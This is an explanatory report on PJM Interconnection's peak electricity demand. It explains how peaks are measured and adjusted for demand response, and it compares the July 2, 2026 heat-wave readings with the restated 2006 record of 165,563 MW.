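# PJM's peak demand in the July 2026 heat wave and the 2006 record of 165,563 MW

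## What is PJM, and how is its peak demand measured?

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage electric grid and the wholesale power market for more than 67 million people in the eastern and midwestern United States. PJM's *Who We Are* lists its territory as the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states: Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia, North Carolina, Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee, Indiana, Michigan and Illinois.

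PJM's record for summer demand is 165,563 megawatts (MW), set on August 2, 2006. Metered demand on July 2, 2026 was lower, but *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate of 168,158 MW for demand before paid reductions. Whether the record was broken depends on which of these two 2026 figures is compared with it.

### What PJM does

PJM's dispatchers tell power plants how much to produce and monitor the flows on power lines, but PJM owns neither the plants nor the lines. It also runs the markets in which plant owners sell electricity and utilities buy it. PJM (2024) compares the job to air traffic control, where controllers direct planes they don't own. At that time, PJM coordinated more than 1,400 generating sources and 88,185 miles of high-voltage line.

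Local utilities own the wires that run to homes and businesses. PJM divides its territory into zones, most of which cover one utility's area, such as Dominion in Virginia, BGE around Baltimore, and Pepco in Washington and its Maryland suburbs. According to PJM's January load forecast report (PJM, 2026), the Chicago zone joined in 2004 and Dominion in 2005. PJM's territory was smaller in 2006 than it is today because four more zones, in and around Ohio and Kentucky, joined between 2011 and 2018.

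The grid stores almost no energy, so power plants must produce, at every instant, what customers are drawing plus what the lines lose as heat. If production falls short, the generators spin more slowly and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it drops far enough, protective equipment starts disconnecting customers and plants, and the outage can spread. PJM therefore holds reserves, which are spare capacity that can respond within 10 or 30 minutes. When those run out, the last resort is to have utilities deliberately cut off some customers to prevent a wider outage.

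The few highest hours of the year get so much attention because the region needs enough power plants to meet demand in those hours, even if some of the plants stand idle for most of the other 8,700 hours.

### Why load peaks on hot weekday evenings

Load is the power that customers draw at a given moment. In summer the part of it that moves most with the weather is air conditioning, which has to remove moisture from the air as well as heat. PJM combines the two in a temperature-humidity index. For temperatures above 58°F, PJM (2026) gives the formula in *Manual 19*, its rulebook for load data and forecasting:

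THI = T − 0.55 × (1 − H) × (T − 58)

T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and H is the relative humidity as a fraction. A 95-degree afternoon scores about 81 at 30% humidity and about 85 at 50%.

Heat also accumulates in walls and roofs, so load can be higher on the third day of a heat wave than on the first at the same temperature. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) describes a separate statistical model for each hour of the day in each zone. The inputs include the weather that drove cooling demand 6 and 24 hours earlier, longer running averages, wind and cloud cover. The models also include terms for each day of the week, July 4 and workdays next to a holiday, because closed offices and factories use less power.

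Demand peaks around 5 or 6 pm because the air is still near its hottest and many workplaces are still running while people are arriving home, turning up the air conditioning and starting to cook. Homes and commercial buildings each account for 37% of PJM's load, and industry for 25%. FirstEnergy, for example, lists the five peak hours of 2023 for one zone, Met-Ed in Pennsylvania, and all five fell on weekdays, in the hours ending at 5 or 6 pm.

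### Five ways to state a peak

PJM calculates metered load for each utility area by taking the metered flow across the area's borders, then adding the output of the power plants inside and a share of the losses on the largest lines. A factory that switches to its own generator therefore shows up as a drop in load, although it may be using as much electricity as before. Rooftop solar panels have the same effect. Utilities can correct their hourly data until the tenth day of the following month, so the first figures after a hot day are preliminary.

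A day's peak demand can be reported as the instantaneous peak, which is the highest single reading of metered load, or as the hourly integrated peak, which is the highest average load over one clock hour. The hourly peak is lower unless load stays constant for the whole hour. PJM reports its 2006 record as an hourly integrated peak.

The unrestricted peak is an estimate of how high load would have gone if PJM had not paid customers to use less. To calculate it, PJM adds an estimate of those reductions to the metered load. It also adds back estimates of load lost in large outages and the effect of any voltage reduction, in which utilities lower the voltage slightly so that equipment draws less power. The PJM manual's rule of thumb is that a 5% cut in voltage lowers load by 1.7%.

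The weather-normalized peak is further from anything a meter shows. After each season PJM re-estimates its forecast model with the latest data and runs it through decades of past weather. For the 2026 forecast it used 31 years, each shifted by up to six days in either direction so that the hot spells landed on different weekdays, which made 403 simulated versions of every year. The median seasonal peak is the weather-normalized one: roughly, what today's customers would draw in an ordinary summer. (PJM's "50/50" forecast is the same kind of median for a future year. Its "90/10" forecast is the level that one simulated summer in ten exceeds.)

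An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Take a small imaginary grid on a hot Thursday in July, with all figures in MW:

| Hour | Highest single reading | Average metered load | Estimated paid reductions | Average plus reductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 pm | 9,790 | 9,700 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 5–6 pm | 9,920 | 9,850 | 300 | 10,150 |
| 6–7 pm | 9,890 | 9,800 | 400 | 10,200 |
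| 7–8 pm | 9,740 | 9,550 | 400 | 9,950 |

The instantaneous peak is 9,920 MW, and the hourly integrated peak is 9,850 MW. The unrestricted hourly peak is 10,200 MW. It comes an hour later because the reductions were still growing after metered load began to fall. A model run in the autumn might estimate a weather-normalized peak of only 9,500 MW, because the day was hotter than the hottest day of a typical year. If this grid's old record was an hourly metered load of 10,000 MW, the operator could truthfully report that metered load stayed below the record and that unrestricted demand exceeded it.

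The unrestricted figure is much less certain than the metered ones because it includes an estimate of electricity that customers did not use, which nobody can meter. PJM estimates this reduction in two ways. Suppose a factory on the imaginary grid would have drawn 8 MW that afternoon but cut back to 4 MW. To pay for energy, PJM measures the reduction from the factory's expected use, or "customer baseline", which gives 4 MW. For capacity obligations, PJM usually measures it from the factory's "peak load contribution", its assigned share of earlier system peaks. If that share is 10 MW, the same cutback counts as 6 MW, ignoring line losses. The manual allows PJM to calculate unrestricted load with either kind of estimate, so a published figure depends on which one PJM used.

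"Unrestricted" demand still reflects some customers' cuts in use. PJM does not add back reductions by customers enrolled only in its price-based program, or by businesses that cut their use on their own on hot days to lower their bills.

PJM has a billing reason for the adjustment. Each summer it picks the five highest daily unrestricted peaks on non-holiday weekdays, and utilities use them to work out each customer's share of the next year's capacity costs. Without the add-back, a customer that was paid to cut its load could also get a smaller share of those costs for the same cut.

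### Demand response

Those add-backs come from demand response, a program that pays customers to draw less power from the grid. Customers join through companies called curtailment service providers, which offer their combined reductions to PJM, submit the meter data and pass on part of the proceeds under private contracts. PJM's *Load Management Report 2024/2025* (2025) counts more than 30 providers and over 2 million customers, including households, factories, schools and farms.

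In one kind, economic demand response, a provider bids a reduction in electricity use into the energy market, much as a plant owner bids output. PJM calls on the reduction when the projected price exceeds the bid. It can do this several times a day, even when there is no emergency.

Providers of the emergency kinds of demand response, which PJM groups together as "load management", commit in advance through the capacity auction, where PJM pays plants and demand response to be available in a future year. Bennett (2026) gives a price of $329.17 per MW-day for the year beginning in June 2026, or about $120,000 a year for one MW of accredited capacity. When PJM calls, nearly all customers must reduce their load to a level fixed beforehand, however much they were using. They also earn an energy payment, which is higher for those who can act faster. *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education*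 (Langbein, 2025) lists offer caps, as of December 2025, of $1,849 per megawatt-hour for customers on 30 minutes' notice, $1,425 for 60 minutes and $1,100 for 120 minutes.

Customers get 30 minutes' notice by default. They get 60 or 120 minutes only because of safety, possible damage to equipment or the time a generator takes to start, according to Langbein (2026), in *Load Management and PRD Review*. In 2024/25, 54% of committed load management was on 30 minutes' notice, 4% on 60 and 42% on 120. For all customers to have fully reduced their demand by 5 pm, PJM's operators have to call those on 120 minutes' notice by 3 pm, based on a forecast.

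Pre-emergency demand response made up 97% of the load management committed in 2024/25. PJM uses it to avoid running short of reserves. The other 3%, emergency demand response, consists of customers' own generators whose environmental permits let them run only in a grid emergency. Generators without that restriction count as pre-emergency demand response. For PJM, a grid emergency means an EEA2, the second of three energy emergency levels defined by NERC, the North American reliability body. At that level, an operator can no longer meet its expected energy needs but still holds its minimum reserves. At the third level, it is cutting off customers or about to. PJM proposed the split between pre-emergency and emergency demand response in a December 2013 filing, according to FERC (2020), the federal regulator of wholesale power.

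PJM usually uses economic demand response first, then pre-emergency, then emergency, according to its *Demand Response Overview* (2023). In February 2026, 3,016 MW was registered as economic demand response and 8,821 MW as load management, according to McAnany's *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (2026). Many customers are in both programs, so the total without double counting is 9,778 MW.

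PJM counts a registered megawatt of load management as less than a megawatt of supply. After this discount, load management provides about 6,000 MW for 2026/27, or 4% of all committed capacity (PJM, 2025). Some caution seems justified, because over six days of real events in the summer of 2025, customers delivered 67% of what providers had committed, compared with 103% in the previous year's tests. Tests come with a day's warning and penalties for failure, whereas none of the 2025 events fell in the officially declared shortage periods when PJM can fine providers for falling short. Langbein also noted that providers told PJM to expect larger reductions than it got. An early estimate of unrestricted load that relied on such reports could therefore be too high.

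### Net load

Net load is load minus the output of wind and solar plants. Gas, coal and nuclear plants, hydropower, batteries and imports from neighboring grids have to cover it. Rooftop solar output is not subtracted because it has already lowered metered load.

On a summer evening, net load peaks later than load does. Solar output drops quickly as the sun gets low, while load comes down slowly because buildings are still hot and people are at home. On the imaginary grid, metered load falls from 9,850 MW between 5 and 6 pm to 9,550 MW between 7 and 8 pm. If wind and solar plants average 1,000 MW in the first hour but only 150 MW in the second, net load rises from 8,850 to 9,400 MW. The other sources then have to supply more power two hours after the metered peak than during it, so a gas plant that breaks down at 7:30 pm can do more harm than one that breaks down at 5:30. Load management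 covers those later hours as well. Its customers have to be available from 10 am to 10 pm in the summer months through the 2026/27 year, and at any hour from 2027/28.

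## How was the 2006 record of 165,563 MW arrived at?

PJM originally reported a peak of 144,644 MW for August 2, 2006. FERC's *Supply and Demand Statistics for PJM* (2007) lists that figure as the summer's peak, and PJM still gave it as the all-time record in the summer of 2010. PJM has since raised the figure by 20,919 MW, or 14%, to 165,563 MW by adding the power that customers of later members were using that afternoon.

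### The day itself

June to August 2006 was the second-warmest summer in the continental United States since records began in 1895, according to *The Summer of 2006*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of demand response (Hopper, Goldman and colleagues, 2007). A July heat wave broke more than 2,300 daily temperature records, and the heat continued into early August. On Wednesday, August 2, the temperature at Philadelphia's airport reached 98°F, and PJM's load peaked between 4 and 5 pm. The grid operators in New York and New England also set records that day (EIA, *Four regional transmission organizations set new or nearly broke demand records*, 2011).

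PJM called on its emergency demand response only in the Mid-Atlantic zones, where customers cut their use by 799 MW on August 2 and 832 MW on August 3. PJM's market monitor counted 6,703 MW of demand response of all kinds that summer, according to ElectricNet (2007), so the emergency call produced about an eighth of the total. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, also ran its own program on August 2, and PJM's price-based program had reached its high for the year, 463 MW, on the afternoon of August 1. Hopper and colleagues give no figure for either program at the moment of the peak.

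The 144,644 MW figure is almost certainly metered load. FERC does not label it, but FERC's figure for the previous summer, 133,762 MW, nearly matches the metered figure of 133,761 MW in PJM's report for that year. The unrestricted figure in that report is 134,219 MW.

### Four additions to the territory

PJM's peak demand had also jumped before 2006 because new members joined. FERC lists a peak of 77,887 MW for 2004 and 133,762 MW for 2005. American Electric Power, Dayton, Duquesne Light and Dominion joined between those two summers.

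To make an old peak comparable with new ones, PJM adds the load each new member utility had during the hour of the old peak. This "coincident" load is usually a little below the utility's own highest load, which may come on another day or at another hour.

The table shows how the figure for the August 2006 peak changed with each addition. The second figure comes from a PJM press release (2011). The last three come from the historical peak tables in PJM's yearly load forecast reports: PJM (2013), PJM (2017) and PJM's *2021 Load Report* (2021).

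| Utility added | Joined PJM | Its own summer peak (MW) | PJM's peak for August 2, 2006, restated (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (2006 membership) | – | – | 144,644, metered |
| FirstEnergy's Ohio area, with Cleveland Public Power | June 2011 | 14,032 in 2011 | 158,258, apparently metered |
| Duke Energy Ohio and Kentucky | January 2012 | 5,642 in 2011 | 165,103, unrestricted |
| East Kentucky Power Cooperative | June 2013 | 2,122 in a normal 2020 | 166,866, unrestricted |
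| Ohio Valley Electric | December 2018 | 56 in a normal 2020 | 166,929, unrestricted |

Adding FirstEnergy raised the peak by 13,614 MW, about what one would expect from its size. The next increase, 6,845 MW, is too large to come from Duke alone. It also includes the switch from metered to unrestricted load, which seems to account for 1,200 MW or more. East Kentucky Power then added 1,763 MW, and Ohio Valley Electric added 63 MW.

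The American Public Power Association (2026), covering PJM's January 2026 load forecast, gives the record summer peak as 166,929 MW without mentioning demand response. This is the unrestricted figure from the 2021 report, which has stayed the same since then because no utility has joined PJM after Ohio Valley Electric.

### What 165,563 MW includes

PJM's operations staff use 165,563 MW, a figure that was already in use in 2019. Their notices usually call it the all-time record without further explanation. A slide footnote by a PJM fuel strategist, Fitzpatrick (2023), in *Northeast Gas Association Regional Market Trends Forum* gives the most informative description: "Includes coincident not-yet-integrated zones." The figure therefore covers utilities that were outside PJM in 2006. Fitzpatrick does not list them, and PJM does not state whether the figure includes demand response.

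The 165,563 MW record appears to cover all of PJM's current territory, with no demand response added back. Adding the increases for FirstEnergy, East Kentucky Power and Ohio Valley Electric to the metered 144,644 MW gives 160,084 MW, so Duke would have to account for the remaining 5,479 MW. Duke's highest loads were 5,561 MW in 2010 and 5,642 MW in 2011, so 5,479 MW is about right for its load at the hour of PJM's peak and leaves little room for added-back demand response.

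If so, the 1,366 MW between 165,563 and 166,929 is PJM's estimate of how much customers cut their use that afternoon. Emergency reductions were 799 MW, and the price-based program and the utilities' own programs could plausibly account for the rest. This is an inference, since PJM does not publish the calculation. The gap matters for 2026 because ReliabilityFirst (2026), the regional reliability body, mentions the 165,563 MW record alongside an unrestricted estimate for July 2.

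A 2016 PJM fact sheet lists the record as 165,492 MW, which is 71 MW lower. The difference is consistent with the load of Ohio Valley Electric, which had not yet joined PJM. Its load was between 42 and 78 MW in the five peak hours listed in PJM's *Summer 2025 Peaks and 5CPs* (2025). However, Utility Dive reported in 2015 that 165,492 MW was a peak from the summer of 2011.

### The record that PJM announced in 2011

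For a time, PJM considered the 2006 record broken. On July 21, 2011, its load reached 158,450 MW without PJM calling on demand response. The next day PJM announced a new all-time high, 192 MW (about 0.1%) above the 2006 peak as restated for FirstEnergy. EIA pointed out that the claim rested on estimated adjustments to the old record. The figure to beat was also not quite settled. In *PJM Heats Up Record Peak Demand*, a blog post from the day of the peak, Hanger (2011) put it at 158,448 MW, 190 MW higher than in PJM's announcement.

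PJM now ranks 2006 first again, ahead of 2011 by 1,710 MW in its operations figures and by 1,405 MW in its load forecast reports. Demand response can explain the reversal in the load forecast reports. PJM adds back a large amount of demand response for 2006 but almost none for 2011, when the metered and unrestricted peaks were only 78 MW apart.

The operations figures put July 21, 2011 at 163,853 MW, close to the 163,684 MW of metered load that PJM once published for the territory with Duke but without East Kentucky Power. Adding East Kentucky Power and Ohio Valley Electric would bring the metered figure to about 165,490 MW, less than 100 MW below the 2006 record for the same territory. It therefore looks as though PJM restated 2006 for all four additions and 2011 for only two.

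PJM's dispatchers did not have to supply the amount of power in either figure. The load on their system peaked at 144,644 MW in 2006. The highest load they had handled before July 2026 was probably in June 2025, at around 161,000 MW.

### The highest peaks from 2006 to 2025

This ranking combines the latest values from PJM (2026) with the older entries in PJM's *June 2025 Hot Weather Update* (2025).

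| Rank | Date | Peak (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | August 2, 2006 | 165,563 |
| 2 | July 21, 2011 | 163,853 |
| 3 | June 23, 2025 | 161,297 (preliminary) |
| 4 | July 22, 2011 | 161,166 |
| 5 | June 24, 2025 | 160,941 (preliminary) |
| 6 | July 18, 2013 | 159,700 |
| 7 | July 17, 2012 | 158,855 |
| 8 | July 20, 2011 | 157,871 |
| 9 | July 19, 2013 | 156,707 |
| 10 | July 29, 2025 | 156,402 (preliminary) |

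It is uncertain which of the two June 2025 days had the higher peak. In July 2025, PJM put the peak at 162,401 MW on June 24 and 161,770 MW on the other day. In the list PJM uses to divide up capacity costs, the summer's two highest peaks are 160,649 and 160,629 MW.

The older entries do not all seem to measure the same thing. In September 2013, PJM (2013) gave that July's peak as 157,509 MW, about 2,200 MW less than the ranking does. The ranking's figure is higher than that day's unrestricted hourly peak of 159,149 MW, which an hourly metered value should not be, so it may be an instantaneous reading.

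August 8, 2007 is also missing from the top ten. PJM puts that day's unrestricted peak at 162,035 MW for today's territory. Customers would have had to cut more than 5,600 MW for the day to drop off the list, which is hard to believe because the emergency call a year earlier had produced 799 MW. PJM probably never restated the 2007 peak for this list. The load forecast reports are more consistent, although they give only one peak per year. Their five highest through 2020 are 166,929 MW in 2006, 165,524 in 2011, 162,035 in 2007, 159,149 in 2013 and 158,219 in 2012.

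### Why the record lasted

August 2, 2006 was an extreme day even for its time. PJM estimates that the summer's peak would have been 154,054 MW in ordinary weather, almost 13,000 MW below the unrestricted peak. The gap between the two was about as large in 2011. From 2014 to 2020, the actual peak never exceeded this weather-normalized estimate by more than about 3,100 MW.

Underlying demand was also shrinking. PJM splits the normalized peak into a base, which it takes from peak loads on days that need neither heating nor cooling, and a cooling load on top:

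| Summer | Base (MW) | Cooling (MW) | Normalized peak (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 95,311 | 58,744 | 154,054 |
| 2008 | 97,213 | 58,946 | 156,159 |
| 2009 | 94,732 | 56,792 | 151,524 |
| 2019 | 89,624 | 59,266 | 148,890 |

By 2019 the base was 5,687 MW below its 2006 level, while the cooling load was about the same. If 2019 had included a day as far above normal as August 2, 2006, the unrestricted peak would have been about 161,800 MW, below the record. The base figures are fairly reliable, because PJM's estimates for 2006 barely differ between the 2013, 2017 and 2021 reports. Its estimates of the cooling load in summer 2006 range from 57,174 to 62,147 MW, so the flat trend in cooling is less certain.

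The recession accounts for part of the fall. Annual electricity use dropped by 5.0% in 2009, and the base fell by about 2,500 MW between the summers of 2008 and 2009. Annual use rose by 5.0% in 2010, a hot year, but the base kept falling. It fell by another 5,100 MW between 2009 and 2019, even though the national economy grew for nearly all of that period.

More efficient equipment is the most likely reason for that second decline. LED bulbs use a fraction of the power of the incandescent bulbs they replaced, and newer refrigerators and motors also use less. More efficient air conditioners may explain why the cooling load did not rise as the region added homes and offices. PJM's historical tables don't separate these effects from other causes, such as factory closures.

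Rooftop solar also reduced metered load, especially in the early and middle afternoon. In every summer from 1998 to 2013, PJM's peak hour fell between 3 and 5 pm. In 2014, 2017 and 2019, it fell between 5 and 6 pm. More solar panels should make the peak later, but three summers are not much evidence that they did.

PJM's planners did not predict the flat years. In January 2011 they forecast that the peak in even an ordinary summer would reach 166,506 MW by 2015 and 172,780 MW by 2019. The normalized peak for 2019 was almost 24,000 MW below that forecast, even though PJM's territory had grown. By 2021 PJM expected growth of only 0.3% a year over the following decade. Its 2026 forecast is for 3.6% a year, largely because of data centers.

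## What did PJM forecast for early July 2026, and what load did its meters record?

PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), a May news release, forecasts a summer peak of about 156,400 MW and gives about 169,100 MW as the highest of its "unlikely but plausible" scenarios. Metered load rose well above the forecast peak on July 1 and 2 but never came near the highest scenario.

### The outlook in May

PJM's 50/50 forecast is 156,400 MW, and its 90/10 forecast, which the summer's highest load has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, is 169,100 MW. These odds account only for weather. If demand from data centers or other customers grows faster than PJM assumes, peaks will pass the 90/10 level more often than one summer in ten.

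PJM's *Operations Assessment Task Force 2026 Summer Study* (Patel, 2026) also lists an intermediate figure, a "non-diversified" 50/50 load of 163,291 MW. This is the sum of each zone's own expected peak, regardless of when it occurs. The 156,400 MW figure is lower because places such as Chicago and Philadelphia rarely have their hottest hour at the same time. When heat covers the whole territory at once, total load moves closer to the sum of the zone peaks.

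All three figures were 2,300 to 2,500 MW higher than a year earlier, according to a May briefing for Pennsylvania's utility regulators by PJM (2026). The 2025 peak, in June, was about 161,300 MW, far above the median (50/50) forecast of 154,000 MW.

### The forecasts in the last week of June

PJM's operations staff make separate forecasts for the coming seven days, based on weather forecasts. At 5 am on Friday, June 26, they expected 141,807 MW on June 29, 150,188 MW on June 30, 157,827 MW on July 1 and 160,892 MW on July 2 (American Public Power Association, 2026). The July 2 forecast was 4,671 MW below the 2006 record.

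PJM raised the forecast over the weekend. On Saturday it told the US Energy Department that it was forecasting "a potential new all-time PJM peak load" for July 2 and expected load on both July 1 and July 2 to exceed the previous year's peaks. By Monday the July 2 forecast was over 166,000 MW, according to *Amid high heat, power demand in PJM territory could set records* (Condon, 2026).

The forecast then barely changed. When bidding in the day-ahead market closed, it was 166,074 MW for the hour from 5 to 6 pm, according to *Queue the Fireworks* (Torres, 2026). On July 2 itself it was 166,241 MW, according to S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand* (2026). That morning, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that PJM was forecasting load above its "hourly integrated record peak" of 165,563 MW.

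The forecast was 678 MW, or 0.4%, above the record. In June, PJM's forecasts of the daily peak had missed by an average of 2.09% (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*), which is about 3,500 MW at this level of load. A new record was therefore only somewhat more likely than not, even without demand response.

PJM's forecast was almost certainly for load before any reductions from emergency demand response, because PJM uses the forecast to help decide whether to call for those reductions. PJM therefore predicted a record for load without the reductions, and its meters would not show that load if it called for them.

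### The heat

A heat dome, a large area of high pressure that traps hot air, pushed temperatures into the 90s in western PJM on June 29 and 30. The East followed on July 1. *June Hot Weather Operations*, PJM's review of the week (Dajewski, 2026), lists Philadelphia at 90°F on June 30, 97°F on July 1 and 102°F on July 2 and 3. ReliabilityFirst lists 101°F there on July 2. That day it was also 101°F in Washington, 95°F in Columbus and 94°F in Chicago, so nearly all of PJM's large cities were hot on the same working day.

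PJM summarizes the weather across 13 states by averaging local temperatures, weighted by load. This average reached 97°F on July 2, which PJM lists as an all-time record. The temperature-humidity index, averaged the same way, reached a record 85. Its daily maximum averaged 76 in the summers of 2015 to 2025. By PJM's formula, 97°F gives an index of 85 when relative humidity is about 44%.

Nights stayed warm, with the week's highest overnight low reaching 83°F in Philadelphia, 80°F in Chicago and 78°F for the load-weighted average. Many people set their thermostats lower than that, so their air conditioners had to run through the night. Walls and roofs also released less of the heat they had stored during the day. Climate Impact Company's *Incoming Heat Surge for High Demand PJM Sector* (2025), a forecast for the June 2025 heat wave, gives this lack of overnight recovery as the reason load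 rises with each day of extreme heat.

Humidity adds to load in two ways. Air conditioners use extra power to remove moisture, and condensing one pint of water takes about as much cooling as a small window unit provides in 12 minutes. Moist air also stays warm at night because the temperature seldom falls far below the dew point. In May, PJM had warned Pennsylvania's regulators that a humid summer would also increase air conditioning use in off-peak hours.

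### Metered load day by day

The weather figures in this table and the loads for the first three days come from Dajewski. The load for July 2 comes from *PJM's Summer Search* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Energy GPS. The last load is an estimate, explained below.

| Day | Load-weighted high (°F) | Temperature-humidity index | Forecast of June 26 (GW) | Metered peak (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
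| Monday, June 29 | 88 | 80 | 141.8 | 144.2 |
| Tuesday, June 30 | 90 | 81 | 150.2 | 149.7 |
| Wednesday, July 1 | 95 | 84 | 157.8 | 161.6 |
| Thursday, July 2 | 97 | 85 | 160.9 | 162.2 |
| Friday, July 3 | 95 | 84 | – | 154 to 156 (estimate) |

Between Monday and Wednesday the average high rose by 7°F and the peak by 17.4 GW, or about 2.5 GW per degree. Part of that increase comes from heat building up in buildings, so one degree alone has a smaller effect. Still, a rise of about two degrees in the forecast temperature would be enough to explain why PJM raised its July 2 load forecast by more than 5 GW in three days.

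Thursday was another 2°F hotter, but metered load rose by only 0.6 GW, mainly because of demand response. PJM had not used load management from Monday to Wednesday. On Thursday the first customers had to cut their use from 1:30 pm, and by the time of the peak PJM had called on all of them. Their providers had told PJM to expect about 6,100 MW of reductions.

Even so, July 1 and 2 both had higher metered peaks than any day of the previous ten years, according to Plante (2026) in *Market Update*. The load on July 2 was probably the highest that PJM's dispatchers had ever supplied, since the higher figures for 2006 and 2011 include utilities that had not yet joined PJM.

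Dajewski charts the loads for July 4 and 5 but does not give the values. The load had probably fallen below Monday's 144.2 GW by Sunday, July 5, when the load-weighted temperature again peaked in the upper 80s and most offices were closed.

### The published readings for July 2

Several figures for the July 2 peak are in circulation:

| Figure | Given by | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 162,713 MW | Dajewski, Baker | Instantaneous peak at 5:55 pm, preliminary |
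| 162,648 MW | FactSet | "Daily peak", probably a near-instantaneous reading |
| About 162.2 GW | Energy GPS | Metered load, probably the hourly average |
| 168.3 GW | Dajewski | "Peak load", with demand response added back |

The 162,700 MW figure in PJM's July 3 statement, which the American Public Power Association relayed, is the rounded instantaneous peak. PJM said at the time that demand response had lowered the peak.

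FactSet (2026), a financial data company, does not say how it measured its 162,648 MW figure, which is 65 MW below PJM's instantaneous peak. For June 30, FactSet gives 150,053 MW, about 350 MW more than PJM does, as one would expect if FactSet used a brief reading and PJM an hourly average. FactSet calls July 2 the highest reading in nearly two decades, but PJM's ranking of past peaks lists a higher peak of 163,853 MW on July 21, 2011.

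Energy GPS's figure of 162.2 GW is the most comparable to the 2006 record as PJM states it. The consultancy's 2025 figure, 160.2 GW, agrees with the metered load of 160,158 MW that Ciabattoni and Chmielewski (2025) list for one clock hour on June 23, 2025. If Energy GPS used the same measure in 2026, hourly metered load on July 2 was about 3.4 GW below the record. The instantaneous peak was 2.85 GW below it.

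### The 168.3 GW in PJM's slides

Dajewski's slides also have a table comparing the heat wave with earlier hot days. Its last row, "RTO Peak Load," lists 160.2 GW for June 23, 2025, 158.1 GW for June 24, 2025, and 168.3 GW for July 2, 2026. RTO stands for regional transmission organization and here means all of PJM. The 2026 figure is 8.1 GW higher than the one for June 23, 2025.

The row mixes different measures of load. The 168.3 GW cannot be metered load, because the highest single reading that day was 162,713 MW. It is close to PJM's preliminary unrestricted estimate of 168,158 MW, although that would round to 168.2. But the 2025 figures are metered. Torres reports real-time load of 158,097 MW for June 24, 2025, which rounds to the figure in the slides. The two highest peaks of 2025 are both about 160.6 GW in the list PJM uses to divide up capacity costs, which adds demand response back.

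PJM's metered peak load rose about 2 GW, or 1.3%, from 2025 to 2026. With demand response added back in both years, the increase was about 7.5 GW. The second figure depends on an early estimate for 2026. The weather was also 2°F hotter in 2026.

Older entries in the row also differ from PJM's list of record peaks. The slides show 154.3 GW for July 17, 2012, while the list shows 158,855 MW. For July 18, 2013, the slides use 157.5 GW, the lower of PJM's two published figures.

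It is less clear whether the 159.4 GW listed for July 3, 2026 is metered load. Load management ran that day from noon until 9 pm, with expected reductions of about 5,000 MW. If 159.4 GW were metered, demand before those reductions would have been around 163 or 164 GW, more than on July 1, which had the same average high and was an ordinary working day. It seems more likely that the July 3 figure is metered load plus the reductions, as the July 2 figure is. Metered load would then have been about 154 GW if customers delivered everything their providers had promised, and about 156 GW if they delivered two-thirds, as in the summer of 2025.

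### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts PJM made on June 26 were close for June 29 (1.7% too low) and June 30 (0.3% too high). The forecast for July 1, five days ahead, was 3.8 GW, or 2.3%, too low.

PJM's final forecast for July 2 was 166,241 MW, about 4 GW (2.5%) above hourly metered load but 1.9 GW (1.1%) below PJM's unrestricted estimate, which is demand before customers' reductions. The second comparison is fairer if the forecast left out emergency demand response, but it depends on how much customers actually cut. If they delivered two-thirds of the expected reductions, unrestricted demand would have been about 166.3 GW, almost exactly as forecast. Dajewski's conclusion that the forecast "performed well for record peak event" therefore holds whether customers delivered all or only two-thirds of the expected amount.

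PJM checks its accuracy using the forecast it makes at 6 pm the day before. That forecast missed the load at the peak hour by more than 3% on seven days in July, according to *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026). Only July 4 was in the heat wave. The forecast for that day was 4.6% too high at the peak hour, and the average error over all hours was 6.3%. PJM makes a separate forecast for its members at 10 am, and July 4 is also the only day of the heat wave among the five misses that PJM (2026) lists for it. The average error at the peak for the month was 1.77%, slightly lower than in June.

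Smoker and Kimmel attribute the July 4 error to weather in the West that was much cooler and rainier than forecast. Clusters of severe thunderstorms crossed the region over the weekend. Chicago had begun to cool a day earlier, with its high falling from 94°F on Thursday to 86°F on Friday. Washington's high rose from 101°F to 102°F over the same two days. Philadelphia's stayed at 102°F, though the National Weather Service had forecast on Thursday that it would reach 104°F on Friday.

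The holiday also reduced load. July 4 fell on a Saturday in 2026, so federal offices and many businesses closed on Friday, July 3. PJM's models account for holidays, but they have little past data on extreme heat on a day off. Dajewski attributes the lower loads to both temperature errors and the holiday weekend, without separating their effects.

Dajewski also lists "possible saturation" as a difficulty in forecasting load, and Baker repeated the phrase on August 3, but neither explains it. It most likely means that at some temperature nearly every air conditioner is already running continuously, so further heat adds less load than the same increase would on a milder day. A model fitted to data from milder days would then overestimate load on the hottest days.

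The July 2 figures provide little evidence for this. Metered load was below the forecast, but the reductions PJM was paying for are enough to explain the whole gap. Saturation may have contributed to the lower loads after July 2, but the holiday and the cooler weather in the West could also explain them.

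## Did demand on July 2, 2026 break the 2006 record?

Metered load did not break the record. It averaged about 162,000 MW between 5 and 6 pm, roughly 3,500 MW below the 165,563 MW of August 2, 2006. PJM's preliminary estimate of unrestricted load in the same hour is 168,158 MW, 2,595 MW (1.6%) above the record. PJM had not confirmed that estimate by December 5, 2026.

PJM's estimate includes 6,113 MW of demand response that nobody had measured when PJM published the estimate. Demand before reductions broke the record only if customers delivered at least 58% of that amount. They more likely than not delivered enough, but the evidence from 2025 makes this less certain than PJM's estimate suggests.

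### PJM's statements in July

In its July 3 statement, PJM gave only an instantaneous reading but said that peak load had likely passed the 2006 record. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM needed 60 days to determine how much the roughly 6,000 MW of demand response had reduced load, and would not have an official preliminary peak until after that.

PJM published a figure anyway in Dajewski's slides of July 9, where it put the unrestricted peak at 168,158 MW and labeled it preliminary and an all-time peak. The slides also list "record peak load served reliably" among the week's successes. PJM did not serve all 168,158 MW, however, because the estimate includes several thousand megawatts that it was paying customers not to draw.

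In a public statement on July 10, PJM described the estimate as "the true demand that the PJM system would have needed to serve" without demand response and similar measures. The same day, however, PJM spokesperson Dan Lockwood told Micek (2026), an energy reporter, that PJM was estimating a new peak but had "not confirmed it at this point", since measuring the demand response would take 60 days.

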